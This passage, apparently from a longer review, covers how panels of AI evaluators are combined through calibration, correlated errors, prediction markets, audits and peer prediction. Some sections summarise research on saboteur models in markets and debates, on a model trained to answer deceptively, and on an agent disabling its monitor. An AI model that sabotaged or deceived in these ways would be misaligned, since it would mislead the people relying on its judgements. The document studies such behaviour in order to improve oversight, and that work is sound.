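An organiser without labels can still check whether an evaluator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about a share's return the next day, one event at a time. In one example, the stated probabilities of a small fall and a small rise were 0.40 and 0.38, but the stated probability of one or the other was 0.82 instead of their sum, 0.78. Someone who could bet at all three prices could guarantee a profit. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2, and the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

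Inconsistent probabilities are a useful warning sign, but a consistent evaluator can still be unreliable. One that calls every answer 99% likely to be correct and 1% likely to be incorrect is perfectly consistent. In the same experiments, irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's probabilities ten times as inconsistent, so an organiser should recalibrate with the exact prompt that the panel will use. One response per case may not be enough either. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

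A developer can instead train a model to report better confidence. One method, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), samples several answers to each training question and sets the target confidence for each answer to

λ × (share of the answers that are right) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

If seven answers out of ten are right and λ is one half, the target is 0.85 for the right answers and 0.35 for the wrong ones. Across the ten answers the targets average 0.70, the success rate on the question, and the difference between them trains the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This training requires a known answer for every question.

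Recalibration thus requires labelled items, although the procedure was attractive because it needed none. An organiser could use sixteen labelled items to estimate each evaluator's competence directly, but for an evaluator that is right 70% of the time, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 22 percentage points. Recalibration instead uses the items to correct the scale of an evaluator's confidence, while preserving any information it carries about which items are hard. The organiser can reuse the same labelled items for every evaluator on the panel, so only new tasks require more labelling.

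## Errors that AI evaluators share

Evaluators with accurate estimates of their own reliability can still form a poor panel if they all make the same mistakes. A prediction market and a weighted vote will still give the same answer for any set of signals, because each trader's stake depends only on its own belief and the price. But the weighted vote is no longer guaranteed to be the most accurate rule. The proof that it is multiplies the evaluators' odds together, which is correct only if their errors are independent.

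Suppose a panel contains three copies of an evaluator that is right 70% of the time, which always return the same verdict, and one unrelated evaluator that is right 80% of the time. At a price of one half in a Kelly market, each copy stakes 0.4 and the better evaluator stakes 0.6, so the copies outbid it by 1.2 to 0.6 whenever they disagree with it. The panel is therefore right 70% of the time, less often than the better evaluator alone. Log-odds weights and a simple majority also produce the copies' verdict. If the three weaker evaluators had erred independently, the same weights would have given 84.7% accuracy.

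Shared errors distort the price as well. When the copies signal "yes" and the better evaluator signals "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.37, but the Kelly price is 0.575. In a scoring-rule market, each evaluator adds its evidence to the current price, so the copies' signal is counted three times and the price ends at 0.76.

### Juries that see the same evidence

Evaluators can share errors without being copies of one another. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, consider jurors who all see the same evidence but interpret it independently. Sometimes that evidence is misleading, so that even a perfect reasoner would draw the wrong conclusion from it. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty.

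For example, suppose all evaluators see the same evidence, which is misleading 10% of the time, and each independently interprets it correctly 80% of the time. A single evaluator is then right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A majority of nine is right 88.4% of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90%. If the nine had the same individual accuracy but fully independent errors, their majority would be right 94.3% of the time. AI panels usually resemble the first case because every member reads the same answer from the system under test, so adding evaluators won't uncover a flaw that nothing in the answer reveals.

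Large groups can tolerate some correlation between votes. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority still converges on the truth if the average correlation is low enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this to many other voting rules and to questions with more than two answers. Its main condition is that the average covariance between different voters' errors shrinks to zero as the group grows.

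A panel could meet this condition by adding models from new, unrelated families. If the panel is made up of unrelated groups of three identical copies, the average correlation between members is 0.25 with nine members but only 0.02 with 99. The condition fails if every new model shares some errors with every earlier one.

Evaluators' errors can also be negatively correlated, meaning that one evaluator is less likely to err where another does. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes Ladha's finding that negative dependence between groups can raise a majority's accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed. In the extreme case, no two evaluators err on the same item, so the majority of three evaluators is always right even if each is wrong on 30% of the items.

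### The effective number of votes

The usual measure of how much a panel loses to shared errors comes from survey sampling. Suppose k evaluators have the same competence q, and r is the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. The share of correct votes then varies from item to item with variance

q(1 − q) × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With independent errors, the variance would be q(1 − q)/k. The correlated panel's vote share is therefore as variable as that of

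k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent evaluators, which is the effective number of votes. However many evaluators join, it can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 25 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula describes how much the vote share varies, which is not enough to determine how often the majority is right. For example, three evaluators with a competence of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4 between each pair's errors have 1.67 effective votes, but their majority could be right anywhere from 57% to 83% of the time. It is right 57% of the time if no evaluator ever errs alone, because the majority is then wrong whenever any evaluator is. If each evaluator errs only alone or together with both of the others, the figure is 83%, which is higher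 than the 78.4% that independent evaluators would achieve.

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers two ways to fill in the missing information. If the only dependence among the evaluators' errors is between pairs, his formula gives 68.3% for this panel, so three evaluators do worse than one. If the probabilities are instead kept as close as possible to those of an independent jury, correlation does not change the majority's accuracy.

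Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often every evaluator is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for panels of three or more. All 67 models in Chen's main test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. A panel that chooses among its members' answers cannot be right on an item they all get wrong, so the rate of shared failure limits its accuracy.

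### Nine judges on four datasets

Kohli measured the effective number of votes for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and for AlphaNLI, which of two hypotheses is more plausible. The reference answer for these three datasets was the majority label of 100 people. For RewardBench, which has fixed reference answers, the models judged which of two responses is better.

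Kohli simulated votes using each judge's measured error rates to predict how accurate independent judges would be. Some items are hard for everyone, so for the three datasets with human labels, the simulation used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
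| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy of a vote weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

The majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted on the three datasets with human labels, and about 7 points less accurate on RewardBench. On MNLI, differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall. Five judges already had 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added very little. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

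All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The effective number of votes gives a better estimate. If we treat the nine agreeing votes as 2.18 independent votes of average accuracy, and assume that the three labels are equally common and errors are evenly spread, the shared answer should be right 92% of the time, close to the observed 90.9%.

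An organiser could apply the same discount to a market of traders with equal constant risk aversion by multiplying the log-odds of the price by the effective number of votes instead of the number of traders. This is exact if the evaluators' evidence is normally distributed and equally correlated between every pair, and a rule of thumb otherwise.

Reweighting the judges hardly helped. Kohli weighted them by their accuracy on labelled items, which gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Weights that also accounted for the correlations gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Estimating reliability from the votes alone gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lost 1.3 on MNLI.

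Correlation is only part of the reason. The judges' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so good weights would have been nearly equal anyway. Li's log-odds weights gained about three points on much larger panels. Kohli also gave each judge one fixed weight per dataset, so the experiment did not test bets that vary with a judge's confidence in each item.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. But the judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

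### Models from different companies

A natural response to shared errors is to choose models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the smaller collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

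Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Replacing a panel's less accurate models with more accurate ones may therefore make its remaining errors more alike.

Agreement on a particular wrong answer can mislead a panel that chooses among several options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so evaluators share an error whenever they err on the same item.

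Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two evaluators both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, it is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two safety judges that each miss 10% of unsafe answers would both miss 1% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, they would both miss 4.6%, and at a correlation of 0.3 they would still both miss 3.7%.

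Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of family made little difference by comparison.

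Family names can also be a poor guide to which models share errors. In Kohli's MNLI test, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, found correlations more closely tied to family, averaging 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

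A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* had only 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge. Chen's results suggest that panels help when their members are about equally accurate. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a simple majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. When the models were about equally accurate, however, a panel of three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

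Newer models don't seem to make more independent errors. Chen's pool included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average correlation between models' errors was 0.46 on the easier questions and 0.38 on the hard ones. By the formula, 15 such models have 2.0 effective votes on the easier questions and 2.4 on the hard ones. These models were answering questions, though, and may share more or fewer errors when judging someone else's answers.

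### A market of identical models

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured shared errors in a betting market. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, traded under the logarithmic scoring rule on questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer. Each copy saw the current price and stated its confidence in an answer. If its confidence exceeded the price, it spent a share of its money equal to the difference.

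The copies gave different answers only because language models choose their words partly at random. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which corresponds to about 1.4 effective votes. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all between 66.0% and 69.6% accurate.

These results show no benefit from adding copies, but they don't establish that the market did harm. The margin of error on the 67.6% is 5.2 points, and two other runs with ten honest copies gave 68.0% and 70.4%. The paper's text describes the 67.6% market as having only honest traders, but a table gives the same figure for a market with one saboteur. The copies reported confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 regardless of their accuracy, so their bets contained little information about their competence.

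Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which a developer trains a model to favour answers that people or other models rated more highly. They compared versions of the same model before and after this training.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
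| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

This comparison shows that preference training makes a model answer more consistently from one attempt to the next. Reducing the randomness of the answers also raised the correlation between copies, to 0.85 at the lowest setting. A model that always gave the same answer to a question would have perfectly correlated copies, even if its errors had nothing in common with any other model's, so the experiment doesn't establish that preference training causes different companies' models to share errors.

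Mixing models helped more than adding copies. Across four small models from different developers, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. For ten traders, this lower correlation raises the effective number of votes from 1.4 to 2.2. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error.

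Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate, in which the models read each other's arguments before answering again. With one saboteur among ten models, the debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%, though their margins of error overlap. With nine saboteurs, the debate was right only 44.0% of the time and the market 59.6%. Debate lets models correct each other's reasoning, but it also lets saboteurs try to persuade the honest models.

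### Different information and human members

If evaluators share errors because they see the same evidence, the most direct remedy is to give them different evidence. One evaluator could run a program while another reads its code, or one could check an answer's sources while another checks its calculations. In the PubMedQA experiment described earlier, a model was much more accurate when it had read the relevant study.

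Giving every model the same tools may not be enough to make their forecasts differ. The four models that forecast the 2026 World Cup searched the web separately, but Ding and colleagues report that all four named the same most likely result in 92% of the matches. More reasoning about the same evidence doesn't necessarily reduce shared errors either. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

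People may add more independent judgement than AI models do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison gives people an advantage, because the reference answers were majority votes of the same annotators. The estimate also treats the annotators as interchangeable.

If models' errors are as correlated as Kohli found on MNLI, a tenth similar model would raise the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 2.21. An equally accurate person with independent errors could add about one vote, but only if given enough weight. In a Kelly market with equal budgets, nine models that agree would outbid that person. The person also has to examine the item carefully; the hurried testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

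### Budgets for related models

The organiser can also limit how much money related models have. If the three copies in the opening example share one unit of money, they stake 0.4 in total against the better evaluator's 0.6, and the panel's accuracy returns to 80%. Pivato describes a similar proposal that Owen made for elections in 1986. When voters fall into groups whose members make correlated errors, a vote among the groups can be more reliable than a direct vote of everyone.

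Most related models are not exact copies, so a single shared unit would give them too little influence. A reasonable rule is to give each of k related models

1/(1 + (k − 1)r)

units, which makes their combined budget equal to their effective number of votes. Three models with a correlation of 0.4 would receive 0.56 units each. This rule inherits the formula's limitations, and it doesn't work in a scoring-rule market with risk-neutral traders, who move the price to their own belief however much money they have. There, the organiser could let only one of several copies trade.

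The organiser no longer has to measure competences, but setting these budgets requires measuring correlations, which takes items with known answers. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes became stable at about 200 to 300 items. Agreement between evaluators is not a substitute for known answers, because two accurate evaluators also agree often. If outsiders can enter evaluators, the organiser also has to prevent anyone from gaining influence by entering the same model under several names.

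A market in which evaluators keep their winnings would correct the error in the opening example without anyone measuring how the evaluators' errors correlate. The better evaluator's money grows faster than the copies' money, and after about six settled questions it can typically outbid them. But such a market rewards the best individual forecaster, so it won't necessarily preserve the influence of a weaker evaluator whose independent errors would improve the panel.

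### Traders who know about the copies

Evaluators with information about which others share their errors could themselves discount the copies, but only if the market lets them use that information. In the one-shot market, a copy with a competence of 0.7 should assign probability 0.7 to its signal being correct, however many other copies exist. If it doesn't update on the price, it has no reason to stake less.

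In the scoring-rule market, a copy of an evaluator has a reason not to count a signal that the price already reflects. Suppose the first copy has moved the price from 0.50 to 0.70. If the second copy has this information, it should leave the price alone, because its own signal adds nothing. Counting the signal again would move the price to 0.84 and lose the second copy 0.07b on average, where b sets the size of the stakes. If all the later copies leave the price alone and the better evaluator then signals "no", the price ends at the correct 0.37.

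To trade this way, an evaluator needs information about its own competence, which evaluators have already traded, and how far their errors overlap with its own. If the errors are partly correlated, it may also need each earlier trader's vote, because different combinations of votes can produce the same price. An evaluator with this information earns money only for evidence that the price doesn't yet reflect, so a copy that trades after the original has nothing to gain.

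## Settling bets when the truth is not observed

An evaluator wins or loses its bet only at resolution, when somebody declares the answer. This is easy for many questions about correctness. For example, the organiser can run a program to learn whether it sorts every list in a test set correctly. Questions about safety are often harder. Suppose the question is whether an AI agent would switch off its monitoring software if it expected not to get caught. If the agent does so and somebody notices, the answer is yes. But a year without a reported incident doesn't settle the question, because the agent may have had no opportunity, or nobody may have noticed.

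The division isn't exact. An expert can read a response and decide whether it explains how to make a weapon. Some factual questions, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime, have no test that settles them.

A serious accident would settle a bet about safety, but it might also prevent anyone from collecting their winnings. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of an employee who estimates their firm's risk of bankruptcy. The firm can pay for the estimate only if it survives, so the employee does best by reporting a risk of zero. Likewise, a trader that expects winnings to be worthless after a catastrophe should buy "safe" at any price below 1.

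### When the declared answer may be wrong

Large prediction markets already use people, software and AI models to settle questions. On Polymarket, anyone can stake money to dispute a proposed answer, and participants then vote with weights that depend on their own stakes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) finds that language models are poor at predicting which questions will be disputed but consistent at resolving disputes. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a Chainlink Labs system that relies on one language model settled 99.7% of sports questions correctly, but only 84–85% of those about politics and cryptocurrency.

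Random mistakes in the declared answer need not change a panel's verdicts. Suppose the declared answer is right with probability r, whichever answer is true, and its errors are independent of the evaluators' errors. These errors move every evaluator's chance of winning its bet towards one half, as faulty labels on test items do. At a price of one half, they multiply each evaluator's Kelly stake by 2r − 1. With r = 0.85, every stake shrinks by 30%, so the same side still has more money staked on it.

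Mistakes do more harm when the resolver shares them with an evaluator. Suppose a copy of evaluator 5, which is right 60% of the time, settles the bets, and the traders know how often they will agree with it. Evaluator 5 is certain to win, so it stakes everything. Evaluator 1 is right 90% of the time but agrees with the resolver on only 58% of items, so it stakes 0.16. The other three evaluators stake 0.16 in total. Evaluator 5 therefore decides every item, and the panel's accuracy falls to 60%.

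### Random audits

If checking every item is too expensive, the organiser can check a random share a of them and refund the bets on the rest. A Kelly trader with one unit of money and a belief b above the price p then chooses its stake s to maximise

a × [b ln(1 + s(1 − p)/p) + (1 − b) ln(1 − s)] + (1 − a) × ln 1.

The last term is zero and a only multiplies the rest, so the best stake is still (b − p)/(1 − p).

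The same reasoning applies to forecasts under a scoring rule. Lehmann notes that experts would have reason to report honestly on the replicability of ten studies even if researchers might repeat only one. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a programme in which traders bet on whether published findings would replicate, and the organisers then tested a stratified random sample of the claims.

Audits don't change the best stake, but they reduce the average reward for careful work. If the organiser checks 1% of items, an evaluator with competence 0.9 that bets at a price of one half gains an average of 0.0064 units per item instead of 0.64. In a scoring-rule market with risk-neutral traders, the organiser can offset this by multiplying payments by 100. The organiser of a market that opens at 0.50 could then lose up to 69 units on an audited item, but no more than 0.69 per item on average.

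The organiser may want to check doubtful items more often. In a one-shot market, this is harmless if the chance of a check depends only on the price, because a trader that ignores its own effect on the price treats that chance as fixed. In a scoring-rule market, a trader could move the price to make a check more or less likely. Dividing each payment by the probability of the check removes this incentive for risk-neutral traders, as long as every item has some chance of being checked.

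The stakes become biased if visible failures make the organiser more likely to check a system. Suppose the organiser checks 20% of unsafe systems, because some of them cause incidents, but only 2% of safe ones. Traders care only about bets that the organiser settles, so they should bet as if the odds of "unsafe" were ten times what they believe. An evaluator that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.10 would bet as if it were 0.53. If the organiser checks only systems that visibly fail, "unsafe" wins every settled bet, and a trader should stake everything on it regardless of its signal.

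Treating the absence of a failure as proof of safety causes the opposite bias. Suppose only 30% of unsafe systems fail visibly within a year, and bets on the rest are settled as "safe". An evaluator that is 90% sure a system is unsafe should then give a bet on "unsafe" a 27% chance of winning, so at a price of one half it would bet on "safe". The organiser could correct either bias if it knew what share of failures become visible, but it has no count of the failures that stay hidden.

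When a random audit exposes an error that several evaluators share, they all lose money. But wrong verdicts on unchecked items remain uncorrected, and the organiser may never find out about them. If a panel makes the same mistake on 50 of 1,000 items and the organiser checks 2% of them at random, the checks have a 36% chance of missing all 50. The auditor must also be able to recognise the mistake. A human expert who runs the code may notice a flaw that every model overlooked, while an AI auditor from the same model family may approve it.

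### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that settles without the true answer. Evaluators report in turn, each seeing all the earlier reports, and after each report the market stops with a fixed probability. The last k evaluators receive a flat fee. The market pays the others under the logarithmic scoring rule, with the final price in place of the true answer. If the final price is 0.70, an evaluator receives 70% of what it would earn if the answer were "yes" plus 30% of what it would earn if the answer were "no". An evaluator does best by reporting the final price it expects.

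If later traders are honest and add independent evidence, this expected price equals the trader's own belief. For example, an evaluator with competence 0.8 who receives a "yes" signal gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. If one more evaluator of the same quality follows, the final price will be 0.94 with probability 0.68 and 0.50 with probability 0.32, so the expected price is 0.80.

When few traders remain, however, a false report can move the final price in its own direction. Suppose the price of "safe" is 0.90, all evaluators have a competence of 0.6, and one of them receives the signal "safe" with only one more evaluator to follow. If it honestly raises the price to 0.93, it expects to gain 0.0059b, where b sets the size of the stakes. If it instead lowers the price to 0.86, as though its signal were "unsafe", it expects to gain 0.0085b, because the next evaluator believes the false report.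 In this example, honesty has the higher expected gain once six evaluators follow.

Srinivasan and colleagues' general formula for k also gives six when all evaluators have a competence of 0.6. When competences range from 0.6 to 0.9, as on the panel of five, it gives about 300. The formula is a sufficient condition based on worst cases, so a smaller number may be enough. But even with k = 6, everyone on a panel of five would receive the flat fee and have no reason to examine the item. To pay an average of five evaluators by score, an organiser would stop the market with probability 1/11 after each report, so the expected number of evaluators would be eleven. The organiser could instead place k trusted evaluators at the end.

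When k is large enough, honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning no trader can expect to gain by lying if it believes the others are honest. The proof makes the usual assumptions that traders share a common prior and that their signals are independent given the truth. There are also dishonest equilibria. In one, everyone repeats the opening price and nobody earns anything, so traders have some reason to avoid it. If the market opens at 0.50 and everyone swaps "yes" and "no", they earn exactly as much as honest traders do.

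In this market, an evaluator that is right can lose when the others share an error. Suppose a system is unsafe, but two evaluators with a competence of 0.8 have signalled "safe" and raised the price of "safe" to 0.94. A third, equally competent evaluator notices the flaw and lowers the price to 0.80. It would earn 1.22b if the market settled on the truth. But if six more evaluators miss the flaw, the final price exceeds 0.999 and the third evaluator loses 0.16b. An evaluator that knows the others tend to miss such a flaw therefore earns the most by predicting their mistake.

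Experiments with people have tested similar designs. Lehmann describes one by Ahlstrom-Vij in which participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that paid the closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones, but many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have understood how the two markets differed. In a smaller experiment by Slamka and others, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

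*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money prediction market in which a lottery picks the winning side, using the final price as the probability. Participants can share their evidence by chat, so they don't have to infer it from the price. The argument that they would trade as if the truth settled the market is not fully formal.

### Markets that pay for test items

A market can collect evidence and settle on that instead of treating the last opinion as the truth. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to deciding which AI model is better at a task. Traders bet on the winner and can submit test questions with answers. Once the market has K questions, it calculates the share θᵢ that each model i answers correctly, then draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(θᵢ/τ). The temperature τ determines how random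 the draw is.

The randomness limits what a trader can gain by withholding items that hurt the model it has bet on. If a trader holds m of the K items, withholding any of them changes the models' winning probabilities by at most m/(τK) in total. Suppose model A answers 80% of the items correctly and model B 60%. At a temperature of 0.1, A wins with probability 0.88, but the bound allows a shift of up to 50 percentage points in that probability when a trader holds a tenth of the items. Limiting the shift to 2.5 points requires a temperature of 2, at which A wins with probability only 0.525. The price is then a poor guide to which model is better. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the lottery and compare the scores directly.

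Traders also receive payment for the items they submit. The market uses the logarithmic scoring rule, but b, which sets the size of the stakes, falls as the quality of the collected evidence rises. A smaller b means a smaller penalty for any forecast short of certainty. If the price is 0.50 and a new item lowers b from 1 to 0.9, the trader that submits it without changing the price earns 0.069 whichever model wins. Hossain and colleagues prove that, with a high enough temperature, no trader can gain more than a chosen small amount by hiding evidence or misreporting its belief, whatever the others do.

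This guarantee covers only items that traders already have. An item that separates the models earns credit whichever model it favours, so a supporter of model A could write many new questions that suit it. The final scores therefore reflect the questions that traders chose to write, which may not represent the task.

An AI judge decides which items to admit, rejecting those that are irrelevant, incorrect or duplicates. Anyone who disagrees can bid for the right to challenge the decision by staking money and writing a counter-argument. The same judge then reconsiders. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back plus a small reward; otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

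Hossain and colleagues decided against letting traders verify each other's items, because someone who has bet on a model would approve only the items that help that model. They acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure but expect better models to reduce its errors.

If the judge shares a misconception with one of the models, the less accurate model could score higher. Suppose model A is right on 80% of the items and model B on 70%. On 15% of the items, A is right, but B and the judge share the same wrong belief. If the market marks those items by the judge's belief, A's score falls to 65% and B's rises to 85%. A challenger who correctly disputes the misconception still has to persuade the judge that holds it.

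This design can settle whether one model is safer than another on a given set of tests. A single item that shows an agent disabling its monitor could also establish that the agent is unsafe, but no number of harmless items proves that an agent would never disable its monitor.

### Peer prediction for language models

Peer prediction pays evaluators according to how their reports relate to other evaluators' reports. Its simplest form pays two evaluators when they agree, which discourages unusual reports. Suppose 90% of systems are safe, and an evaluator with a competence of 0.8 receives the signal "unsafe". Another evaluator with the same competence has a 62% chance of receiving the signal "safe", so the first evaluator is more likely to get paid if it falsely reports "safe".

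Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a method that rewards informative answers instead of popular ones. One model's answer, the source, helps another language model, called the expert, to predict a third model's answer, the target. The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

added up over all targets and experts. The expert supplies both probabilities. An answer scores well if it makes the other answers easier to predict than they were before.

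In the example above, an expert that knows the base rate and the competences would give an honest report of "unsafe" an average score of 0.037 and a false report of "safe" an average score of −0.036. The false report agrees with the other evaluator more often, but that evaluator was already likely to report "safe", so predicting it adds little to the score.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all models share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. With different priors, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. The theorems do not cover collusion, and they concern only whether a model reports the answer it has, which may be wrong.

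The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and models from 2024. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. This second round worked better than training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

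Small experts also did well at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more.

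The scores measured correctness less reliably. The table below shows how they correlated with whether answers were right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

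Models that share errors can earn very high scores. If the prior is even, two evaluators with independent errors and competences of 0.8 earn an average of 0.066 per item. Two copies that always return the same verdict earn 0.69 on every item, even when the verdict is wrong, because each verdict predicts the other perfectly. A panel's organiser would therefore pay the copies about ten times as much, although they provide less information about the truth.

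In an experiment with four participants, Qiu and colleagues varied how many were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A majority that shares a misconception could have the same advantage without intending to deceive.

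### The record with human subjects

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for paying people without knowing the truth and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend any of them yet. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and others, participants played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. People who received a fixed amount were more honest. The game made coordination easy and honesty took no effort, so it was a hard test for peer prediction. Copies of one AI model might coordinate even more easily, since they often give the same answer without communicating.

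Many other studies told participants that honesty would maximise their pay but didn't explain the payment rule. This promise often worked. In one study, people who were asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%. Those who had also heard the promise said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. These studies tested little more than the promise, so they don't show that the payment rule itself works.

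Results are more encouraging when the design has a good substitute for the truth. Karger and others asked 1,284 people to make forecasts and paid some of them for predicting the forecasts of a proven expert team. This group was significantly more accurate than people with fixed pay, and about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. In another experiment, participants did more work to gather evidence before betting when their pay depended on other people's bets than when it was fixed, but less than when it depended on the truth.

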